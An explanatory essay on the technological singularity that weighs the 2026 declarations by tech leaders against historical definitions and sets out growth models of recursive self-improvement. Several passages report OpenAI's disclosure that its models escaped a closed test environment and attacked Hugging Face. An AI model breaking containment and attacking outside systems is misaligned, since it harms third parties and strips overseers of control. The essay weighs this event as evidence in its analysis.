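# The singularity debate, and whether institutional change can be judged without settling it

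## What do people mean by a technological singularity?

A technological singularity is a supposed break in history caused by accelerating technology. Most people who use the term today are thinking of artificial intelligence (AI), especially AI that helps build better AI. The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down, for instance by going to infinity, and from physics, where the best-known singularity lies at the centre of a black hole. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to human history in the 1950s, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tied it to intelligent machines in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised it in 2005.

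These writers meant different things by "singularity", as do people who use the term today. In 2026 the heads of several technology companies announced that the singularity had begun. Most have not said which meaning they intend, and whether they are right depends on it.

### The declarations of 2026

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, made the mildest of the announcements. He closed Google's developer conference on 19 May with the line "We're at the foothills of the singularity". Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, interviewed him a few hours later, and Hassabis explained that the word "means the era that we're in". That fits poorly with "foothills", which suggests that the singularity is still ahead. A definition he gave Bloomberg a few months earlier fits better. Digital Today, a South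 Korean news site, reports that he then equated the singularity with reaching full artificial general intelligence, a machine with human-level ability across the board. On a Stanford podcast in June, which McDowell (2026) presents, he again placed the singularity in the future, saying that in ten years people would realise "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity now".

Elon Musk and Sam Altman went further in July. Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X on 22 July (Shivam, *AI singularity explained*). In January he had posted that "2026 is the year of Singularity" (Fair Observer, *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*). Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "We are now, like, in the singularity" and then "This is the moment" on the podcast *Relentless* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*), in an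 episode dated Saturday 25 July (Zahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*). Both July statements came within days of OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Others who declared a singularity later in the year meant different things by it. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told shareholders that they had decided to treat 1 January 2026 as the start of the singularity. They explained in their letter, which FT Alphaville's *the silicon god delusion* quotes with some scorn, that "we simply saw a large inflection in long-run trends", such as the rate at which people start new firms. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said "The singularity is here" in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International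 Monetary Fund and the World Bank. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*, Clark was describing a loop in which AI speeds up science and the resulting discoveries lead to better AI.

Musk claimed again on 22 November that superintelligence had arrived, and welcomed his readers to the Singularity. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, replied drily that we have superintelligence but still no car that can drive itself in all conditions. Ziua News' *Elon Musk ne-a urat pe X* (2026) records both posts. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that on the same day Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote only that "superintelligence is arriving," in a warning about loss of control.

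By then the popular meaning had become very broad. In *Welcome to the singularity*, Kahn (2026) sums up how Silicon Valley's leaders see the singularity: a turning point at which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up. People could have said much the same of the railway or the telegraph.

### The replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI hype, complained that none of the executives had defined the word. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he supplied several definitions and argued that the world meets none of them. He wrote that technology has not escaped human control, since people can still switch the systems off, that people have not merged with machines, and that current AI falls well short of the best humans. He counted at most two tasks that AI could do out of ten he had listed for a bet about eighteen months earlier.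 He found Hassabis's "foothills" the safest of the slogans.

Marcus's objection about control is his weakest. People could in principle switch the systems off, but they might not notice in time or agree to do it, and Marcus himself concedes that greed keeps them from trying. His complaint about definitions is harder to answer, because anyone who claims that an event has happened should be able to say what would have shown that it had not.

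Shivam collects the views that several researchers gave to Business Insider. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed his own statement. He pointed to Altman's recent forecast that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028, which would be odd if Altman thought AI was already improving itself. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement, because present systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him comparing them to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Of those whom Shivam lists, only the author James Barrat agreed with Altman, citing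 the Hugging Face attack.

That attack is weaker evidence than it looks. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would involve an AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Losing control of a system for a few days is a serious security failure, but it does not show that the system can design a better version of itself.

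Axios (2026) published its interview with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, on 23 July, two days before Altman's podcast came out, so Huang was not answering Altman, although press accounts often list him among those who did. In that interview he called it "complete nonsense" that AI would end humanity. He also said that some of the talk was "all made up". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic ‘complete nonsense’* lists the singularity and machine consciousness among his targets, but the list is the site's paraphrase. In March, as Shivam notes, Huang had said on Lex Fridman's podcast that he believed artificial general intelligence had effectively arrived. The two remarks need not contradict each other, because general intelligence and the singularity are separate ideas.

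### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system with human-level ability in any discipline. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* contrasts it with AI that performs well only in the fields its makers trained it for. People disagree about how to measure "human-level" ability, which is partly why Huang can say AGI is here while Hassabis says it is coming.

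Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Bostrom's 1997 definition, reprinted in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012), covers scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, and leaves open what the system runs on and whether it is conscious. This breadth matters for Musk's November claim, which he made amid reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's Claude model, believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Nobody had verified the proof, and even a correct one would show excellence in only one field.

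Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week, dispute that machines can be ranked against people in this way. They say that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing" and that AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do. If they are right, there is no single date when machines become "smarter than humans", and every definition that uses the phrase has the same problem.

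Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the work that produces better AI, so that each gain helps to produce the next. In practice it looks more like a matter of degree than the checkable, yes-or-no threshold that Shivam describes. An AI that writes a tenth of its successor's code is doing a little of it, and an AI that picks the research questions, runs the experiments and trains the successor is doing nearly all of it. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* uses the word "full" only when AI repeatedly helps to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. Axios reported in the summer of 2026 that the industry had not met that standard, because people still chose the research goals, validated the results and ran the computing infrastructure.

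Recursive self-improvement might lead to an intelligence explosion, a runaway rise in which each generation of machines designs a better one, faster. But if each improvement makes the next one harder to find, AI could keep improving itself at a modest pace for decades without an explosion. Working out when an explosion would occur takes some mathematics.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

People worried about machines that could mend their own faults before there were computers. Danaylov begins his collection with an American editor, R. Thornton, who wrote about a new mechanical calculator in 1847 and wondered whether such machines might one day "think of a plan to remedy all their own defects". The word "singularity" came later. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to von Neumann, who had died the year before, and recalled a conversation they had about the accelerating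 progress of technology. Von Neumann had the impression that this progress was heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. The remark is known only from Ulam's recollection, and it doesn't mention AI or specify what could not continue.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described a mechanism in 1965, though he never used the word "singularity". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever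 make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who repeat the line often drop that condition, as Danaylov does, though Marcus quotes it in full.

Good's short argument relies heavily on the word "unquestionably", because a machine's ability to design a better machine doesn't settle how much better the new one will be, or how soon it will come. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers broke the reasoning into a chain of premises that a critic can dispute one at a time: people will build human-level AI; human-level AI will lead to AI that is smarter than any human; and that will lead to AI as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. Each step holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a catastrophe or a decision to stop. The later steps also need a method of building AI that people or machines can keep extending. If the method reached human level but could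 go no further, the chain would end there.

Vinge used von Neumann's word, "singularity", for the arrival of machines like Good's. In the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he wrote that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will have reached a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He came to this idea as a novelist. He reasoned that a writer cannot describe a future run by minds greater than ours, so a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war along the way to keep its world intelligible. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he expected that we would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and he described the event as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

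Vinge listed four ways a singularity might come about: a computer that wakes up, a large network that wakes up together with its users, an interface so close that its users count as superhumanly intelligent, or biological improvement of the human brain. He did not insist on a self-improving computer. All four routes lead to a mind greater than ours, and he thought that was enough to make the future unpredictable.

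Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) shifted the emphasis to the pace of change. He defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so quickly, and with such deep effects, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He extended long-run trends, above all the falling price of computation, to predict human-level machine intelligence around 2029 and a merger of human and machine intelligence around 2045. The kind of transformation he described includes medicine, business and death as well as AI.

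### Attempts to make the break measurable

In the strictest, literally mathematical reading, a singularity is a point where a measured variable becomes infinite, which is one of the dictionary senses Danaylov lists. Exponential growth never reaches such a point, because a quantity that doubles every two years is still finite on every date. Hyperbolic growth reaches it in a finite time. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite, so the formula must stop working by that date at the latest. The useful part is the prediction that doubling times will keep shrinking as the date approaches, which can be checked with data.

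Economists have a version defined by growth rather than intelligence. In a 2015 paper, William Nordhaus asked whether the world was approaching an "economic singularity", a boundary beyond which advances in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. This definition is appealing because governments already collect the figures. A singularity in this sense need not coincide with one defined by intelligence. An AI laboratory might experience an intelligence explosion years before companies, regulators and workers changed what they do, a delay that Axios thinks likely. Growth could also take off because there were many machines of only human ability.

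Amnon Eden and his co-authors, introducing the collection *Singularity Hypotheses* in 2012, found three recurring themes: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. One can read these as features of a loose family of ideas, each of which has some of them, or as a definition that requires all three. The stricter reading would exclude steady acceleration without a break, and a break without superintelligence. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea, follows the stricter reading and describes a sequence in which self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion and then to "a fundamental discontinuity in human history", after which our fate depends largely on how we deal with artificial agents.

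Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity", of June 2025, applies the term to something far less drastic. He wrote that humanity was already past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started, but he described a gradual process in which people are astonished by a new ability, get used to it and expect the next. AI was by then helping researchers to do AI research, which Altman called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he acknowledged that this was different from a system rewriting its own code without people (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The word "larval" suggests that he was describing an early phase. The podcast remark a year later omitted that qualification.

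### Where the definitions collide

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted definitions of the singularity into three schools. He called them Accelerating Change, whose best-known member is Kurzweil; the Event Horizon, where he put Vinge; and the Intelligence Explosion, which descends from Good and where he put himself. Yudkowsky argued that many of the definitions are incompatible, although people tended to mix the three schools as though they reinforced one another.

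The sharpest conflict is between Vinge and Kurzweil. Vinge chose the word "singularity" because he thought no one could predict what the world would be like after superhuman intelligence arrived. He could still consistently forecast the arrival itself, as he did in 1993. Kurzweil extends his curves past the arrival of human-level AI, which he expects by 2029, and describes life in 2045. This works only if the future after superhuman intelligence is predictable at least in outline. If Vinge is right, Kurzweil has no grounds for extending his curves beyond 2029.

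Kurzweil's account is also hard to reconcile with Good's. Good argues that once machines take over the design of machines, progress should rise above its earlier trend, because the designers themselves are improving. Kurzweil's curve continues through that moment unchanged. If AI passed the best human researchers and the long-run trends carried on exactly as before, Kurzweil could claim success, and Good's followers would need to explain why progress hadn't sped up.

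The schools can be reconciled if each gives up its boldest claim, a point Yudkowsky made by separating each school's core claim from a stronger one. The core claims are that technological progress speeds up further progress, that minds smarter than ours are hard to predict, and that intelligence can be used to produce more intelligence. The schools conflict when they add that the dates are predictable, that nothing at all can be said about the aftermath, or that the rise in intelligence will be abrupt. However, the core claims do not imply a date for the singularity, which is what the declarations of 2026 all concern.

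Later writers did not agree on the sorting either. Danaylov thinks that Vinge belongs to the Intelligence Explosion as much as to the Event Horizon. The futurist John Smart expects a permanent phase change in which technology becomes autonomous, surpasses human minds or improves itself almost instantly, but he does not think the aftermath must be incomprehensible. Michael Anissimov, another advocate, wanted to limit the idea to smarter-than-human intelligence that accelerates progress, leaving out life extension, nanotechnology and flying cars. Danaylov ended by inviting readers to supply the seventeenth definition on his list, and admitted that the word may mainly serve to show or hide our ignorance.

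The comparison with physics has added to the confusion because it mixes up two parts of a black hole. Telling the Future, a newsletter on forecasting, explains the singularity as the point where the equations for curved spacetime stop making sense, as happens when one divides by zero. The event horizon is the surface around that point, and nothing that crosses it can return or send a signal back. Vinge's 1983 image refers to the centre of the black hole, but the property he wanted, that nobody outside can see in, belongs to the horizon. The newsletter acknowledges that he may not have intended a strict analogy.

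The analogy with physics can mislead even when it is meant loosely. Physicists have equations for gravity and can show where they fail, but there is no comparable law of human affairs that could break down at a definite point. Forecasts have always become less reliable the further ahead they look. A horizon in physics also has an exact location, whereas the limit of human foresight moves forward with the forecaster. People in 1900 could not foresee 1990, but nobody calls a year in between, such as 1945, a singularity for that reason. Kurzweil, who kept the name, conceded in his book that his own version contains no mathematical rupture, because the growth rates stay finite.

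Bostrom used the analogy differently in 2026. Someone who falls into a large black hole crosses the horizon without feeling anything, though they can no longer return, and humanity might pass its own point of no return in the same way. The analogy is a fair warning against taking comfort in daily life seeming normal, but it does not support Altman, because if people cannot notice the crossing, he cannot have detected it either. Vinge expected talk of the singularity to become commonplace as the event approached, and thought its arrival might still come as a great surprise. On his account, a year full of declarations is at most a sign that the singularity is approaching.

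### The 2026 claims against each definition

Marcus tests the claim against one definition after another. This works better when the evidence on both sides is laid out, so the table gives that evidence for each of the seven versions. The last column covers what the people who made the declarations have shown, not what may yet turn out to be true.

| Definition | What one would observe if it were true | What would count against it | Do the 2026 claims meet it? |
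|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon of prediction (Vinge) | Minds greater than ours drive events, and skilled forecasters lose their edge even on questions a year or two ahead | Forecasts about technology and society remain about as good as before | Not shown. Altman still gives dated forecasts, and nobody has demonstrated that forecasting has failed |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Chalmers) | AI designs its successors with little human help, and each generation brings the next one sooner | People still choose the goals and check the results, or each gain is harder to get than the last | No. Axios found people still doing both, and Bostrom sees "first stirrings" |
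| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Long-run trends hold through human-level AI, and people merge with machines around 2045 | The trends flatten, or progress leaps off the curve | In part. Fast progress fits the approach, but Kurzweil's own date is nineteen years off |
| Infinite quantity at a finite date | The doubling time of a stated quantity keeps shrinking over many doublings | The doubling time holds steady or lengthens | No. None of the declarations names such a quantity |
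| Economic break (Nordhaus) | Growth of total output climbs well above its historical range and goes on climbing | AI improves for years while growth stays near its old rate | No. Stripe points to new firms, and Clark to a scenario for 2030 |
| Composite (Eden), read strictly | Acceleration, a sharp break and superintelligence all appear | Any of them is missing | No. The case for acceleration is the best of the three |
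| Gentle singularity (Altman) | AI keeps gaining abilities, and people get used to them | AI stops improving for several years | Yes, though the test is easy to pass |

Altman's claim is true only under his own definition, and under that definition it could hardly be false. Computers have been gaining abilities that people soon take for granted since at least the 1950s, so the gentle version needs a further condition to be informative, such as a rate of improvement or a share of research that AI must carry out. OpenAI's forecast for March 2028 could supply one, because it concerns how much of the company's research AI does, which an outsider with access could measure.

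In the economic row, Clark and the Collisons both rely on numbers. Clark cited a scenario by Anthropic's economists in which United States output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030, or a little over 9 percent a year for four years. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, and if the rate kept rising, it would be strong evidence of a break in Nordhaus's sense. But Clark presented the scenario as an extreme case, and a model of what might happen by 2030 cannot show that something began in 2026. The Collisons use observed data on new firms, which a payments company is well placed to collect. But this one series is not enough to show a wider historical change, because cheap software could lead many more people to register a business without much change in what the economy produces. The Collisons were candid about the uncertainty, calling the term fuzzy and their date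 a working assumption for running a company.

New evidence could change the answer fastest in the intelligence explosion row. "Little human help" can become "almost none" over a few generations of models, and outsiders see only what the laboratories choose to publish. Russell's argument from Altman's own timetable is good evidence about what Altman believed in July 2026, but weaker evidence about the machines, since progress can come earlier or later than a company expects.

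Vinge's horizon may be impossible to confirm. A run of failed forecasts could mean that minds greater than ours have taken over events, but it could also mean that the forecasters were bad or the year was unusual. We would need independent reasons to think such minds exist, and those would have to come from one of the other rows.

Without choosing among these definitions, we can ask who or what now settles the decisions that governments, firms and courts make. The answer could change a great deal even without a singularity.

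## Under what conditions would self-improvement run away?

Self-improvement runs away when each gain makes the next one arrive sooner. AI that helps build better AI might do that, but it might also improve at a steady pace, or more and more slowly. The outcome depends on whether the AI systems doing the research get better faster than the remaining discoveries get harder.

### From "better" to "faster"

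Chalmers argued that human-level AI would lead to AI smarter than any human, and then to AI as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. He allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each later step, so someone could accept the whole argument without expecting anything that feels like an explosion.

Not every way of making intelligence can be extended past human level. Human reproduction, for instance, reliably produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can adjust it to produce much more. The last step, to AI far beyond us, also requires what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that a rise in intelligence brings a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent machines. If every machine builds a successor 10 percent better than itself, the fiftieth successor is more than a hundred times better than the first machine. If the gain instead halves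 each time, to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, every machine still builds a better one, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first.

Even if the proportionality thesis is true, each generation may take as long as the last. If every generation takes a year, constant 10 percent gains produce steady exponential growth. Good moves from the claim that a machine can build a better machine to the claim that each step comes faster, but the second claim needs separate support. Chalmers supplied some in an argument about speed. Suppose that designing a computer twice as fast takes two years of thinking, and that this thinking is always done on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on, so all of them fit into four years. This works only if every doubling takes the same amount of thinking, and in most fields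 of research later discoveries take more.

### A model of the race

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) drops that assumption in a toy model. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, examined whether self-improvement could run away through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. In the model, one artificial researcher runs on those chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

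If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it eighteen, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last (two, then three, then 4.5), the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

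Economists write the same race as an equation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI research, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses it for technology in general:

dA/dt = a · A^(1−β) · R^λ

A is the level of AI technology, for example how much research a given set of chips can do, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. R is research effort, measured as the number of researchers adjusted for how good they are. The constant a sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well extra effort at any one time turns into extra progress. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only about 52 percent if λ = 0.6, because some of them repeat each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. If β = 0.5, each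 doubling of A cuts the growth rate from the same research effort by about 29 percent.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. If AI does all of it, R rises in step with A, and the growth rate of A becomes

growth rate = a · A^(λ−β)

The returns to research, r = λ/β, are the number of doublings of A that one doubling of research effort yields. If r is above 1, growth speeds up as A rises, and the loop runs away. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth slows down, though A never stops rising.

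Two cases with different outcomes can look similar at first. Both start at a level of 1 with a continuous growth rate of 100 percent a year.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.5, β = 0.6 (r = 0.83) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 0.67 years | 0.72 years |
| Each later doubling | about 7% shorter than the last | about 7% longer than the last |
| Level after 1 year | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Level after 2 years | 9.3 | 6.2 |
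| Level after 5 years | 1,024 | 58 |
| Level after 9 years | 10 billion | 613 |
| Level after 10 years | infinite | 1,024 |

The first doublings take 8.0 and 8.6 months. Forethought cites an estimate that training efficiency for language models doubles every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. Data this imprecise could not show whether a loop is accelerating toward infinity or already slowing down.

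The ratio r determines whether the formula goes to infinity. The time this takes is 1 divided by the product of the starting growth rate and (λ − β), which gives ten years in the first case. With λ = 1 and β = 0.83, r is again 1.2, but the formula goes to infinity after six years. Software can also improve quickly before progress fizzles. In one of Forethought's examples, r is only 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, yet software improves about thirtyfold within a year.

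### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over any research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. If software efficiency doubles every year while the number of researchers doubles every eighteen months, r is 1.5.

Forethought relies mainly on estimates by Epoch AI, an institute that measures trends in AI. For computer vision, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The other central estimates are 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought gives computer vision the most weight because it most resembles present-day AI.

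Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite later estimates by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values for r run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The numbers are too uncertain to rely on heavily, however. The essay *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which covers computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, finds compounding returns quite likely, but its ranges include values both below and above 1, and its measures of research input and output are very imperfect.

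These estimates also count only researchers, although laboratories bought far more computing power over the same period as well as hiring more people. To the extent that the extra computing power produced the gains, r is too high for a loop that has to run on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought also points out that the computer-vision figure measures the efficiency of training a system, whereas the toy model needs the efficiency of running one.

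### Chips, experiments and the last human tasks

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. With L for thinking labour, C for the computing power available for experiments and w for the weight of computing power, research effort is

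R = [w · C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−w) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is above 1, enough clever researchers can eventually make up for missing experiments, and self-improvement still runs away, but if σ is below 1, they can't. With σ = 0.5, equal weights, and one unit of each input to start, ten times as much thinking raises research effort by 82 percent, and unlimited thinking at most doubles it. AI progress would then surge while artificial researchers were still scarce. After that, R would stop rising with A, ideas would keep getting harder to find, and growth would slow again even if r had looked well above 1.

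The usual reply is that better software lets the same chips run more experiments. That works if small experiments can show what will succeed in large systems. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers already extrapolate from very small runs and might get better at it.

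Tasks that only people can do set a similar limit. Tadepalli models research as many tasks, all of which must be done, and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a chip does on those tasks. He objects to models that add up all research labour, because they imply that enough first-year computer-science students could replace a star researcher such as Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

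When AI takes over some research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ between tasks, automating half of them allows at most about six times as much research as people would do alone, and automating 90 percent allows at most about 370 times as much. Those ceilings assume unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, but with a fixed stock of chips, more labour requires more efficient AI. Tadepalli therefore uses one version of r for the range of tasks AI can do and another for its efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. People remain the bottleneck if AI cannot do the last tasks, however efficient it is, and the chips supply too little labour if AI can do nearly everything but inefficiently. His estimates put r for efficiency so close to 1 that an explosion occurs in 49 percent of his simulations.

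In this model, AI never takes over all of research. A runaway requires the human share to shrink fast enough, but not to reach zero. This helps with a puzzle that *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) reports from an AI safety meeting in October 2026. Conitzer's working group had to set conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement, and soon asked whether the term applies while people still do some of the steps. For acceleration, how fast the human share shrinks matters more than whether any people remain.

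### Work that has to wait its turn

Under the growth equation, a large enough workforce can make any advance in any length of time, however short. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. In his example, no number of today's engineers could join the team at a robot factory and double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds, and each round can start only after the previous one is finished.

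AI research has the same problem. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, and more chips allow more runs at once without shortening any of them. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Trammell therefore adds another quantity to the model, "parallelization technology", which is whatever lets many researchers work usefully at the same time. Examples would be an accurate simulator of the factory or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology, then limits effective research.

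If the means of coordination improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate only once. Trammell expects a large jump in coordination at the start, because copies of one AI system can share code and records without years of training. Progress could then look explosive for a while before settling at the pace at which coordination improves.

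In the growth equation, this means that λ falls. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a growing population of AI researchers might take the easily divided tasks first, leaving work that is increasingly hard to divide. If λ fell from 0.6 to below 0.5 in the first worked case, the runaway would fizzle out partway through. Historical estimates of r cannot rule this out, because they cover a period when the number of researchers grew far more slowly than it would after automation. Trammell does accept one inference from them, that a loop on fixed inputs would not explode in his model either if AI software had improved more slowly than research inputs grew. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording when extra agents stop helping.

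### Delays and ceilings

Training a frontier model can take three months or more, and an improvement cannot help with further research until a working system contains it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this delay in a model that resembles the mathematics of epidemics. His reproduction number is the boost that a small gain in AI gives to later research, multiplied by the share of that boost that survives testing, review and deployment, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this number is above 1, a small gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. If there is no delay and everything else stays constant, the number equals r.

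The delay limits how fast the loop can amplify gains but doesn't affect whether it amplifies them. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a gain can grow by at most half every six months, no matter how much research a laboratory does in that time. Money and chips can also speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence of a runaway, and a loop can cross the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate.

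Burtsev's reproduction number can start above 1 and later fall below it. In his main example, progress gets harder without limit as AI approaches a frontier, the best that its current methods allow. If the boost to research stays constant and the number starts at 1.5, it falls to 1 when AI is a third of the way from its starting point to the frontier. Self-amplification then ends, although AI keeps improving. A new method could move the frontier and start the process again. The model also implies that self-improvement could run away across several laboratories even if it would not in any one of them alone. If two laboratories each have a number of 0.8 from their own work and gain another 0.3 from each other's, their combined number is 1.1.

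Physical limits would eventually end the growth. Chips can do only so many useful operations per second, and every problem takes some minimum number of steps to compute. Nobody knows how far off these limits are, and the distance matters a great deal when r is only a little above 1. In the first worked case, a thousandfold improvement takes about five years and only doubles the growth rate, from 100 to 200 percent a year. If software had only a thousandfold improvement left in it, that runaway would end before it looked very different from fast exponential growth. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the same improvement takes just under two years, and the growth rate rises more than thirtyfold.

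### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the best-known general case against a runaway in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He disputes the claim that self-improving machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That would require very fast growth sustained for a long time, so he thinks defenders of the claim need unusually good evidence. He argues that they rely on growth assumptions that the history of research contradicts.

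His main example is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took about eighteen times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Ideas do get harder to find, as Thorstad says, but the model already includes this effect, which β measures. Over those four decades, density doubled about twenty times while research effort doubled a little over four times. That makes r nearly 5 for chip density, so the example usually offered against runaway growth comes from a field where the returns to research were far above the threshold.

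Thorstad replies that transistors are not intelligence. He points out that in areas such as chess and weather forecasting, computing power had to grow exponentially to produce roughly steady gains in performance. If intelligence lags behind its inputs in that way, a high r for chips proves little. But whether gains are steady depends on the scale. A chess player who gains 400 rating points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in ratings is an exponential rise in the odds. Intelligence has no natural unit that would settle which scale is right. The growth model avoids this problem by measuring A through its effect on research output, but someone still has to measure that effect.

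Thorstad also argues that a single persistent bottleneck can halt growth and that physical resources are finite. Both points are right. In the models above, a bottleneck stops a runaway if the scarce input stops growing and no other input can replace it. A runaway can still start when resources are finite, but it must eventually end, and the growth before then may be small or enormous.

His case is therefore much stronger against growth over many orders of magnitude than against a surge lasting a few years. Growth on that scale requires r to stay above 1 at AI capability levels for which there are no data, and the published estimates are all based on human researchers working on much weaker systems. A surge requires only that existing trends continue a little longer after automation.

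### Telling better from worse

All these models assume that AI research produces improvements. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) questions whether a language model can improve at all by learning from its own output. The argument starts from the usual training objective, which rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its training data. If the data come from the model's predecessor, the best possible result is an exact copy of that predecessor.

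A model trained on a limited sample of its predecessor's outputs tends to be worse than a copy. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity by the chance that two random outputs differ. If each generation learns only from N outputs of the last, this chance falls on average by a fraction 1/N per generation, as rare outputs drop out. With 100 outputs per generation, half the diversity is gone after about 69 generations. Outside data can prevent the decline even if their share of the training data falls towards zero, provided it falls slowly enough. In their example, shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually remove all of the original error, whereas shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave half of it permanently.

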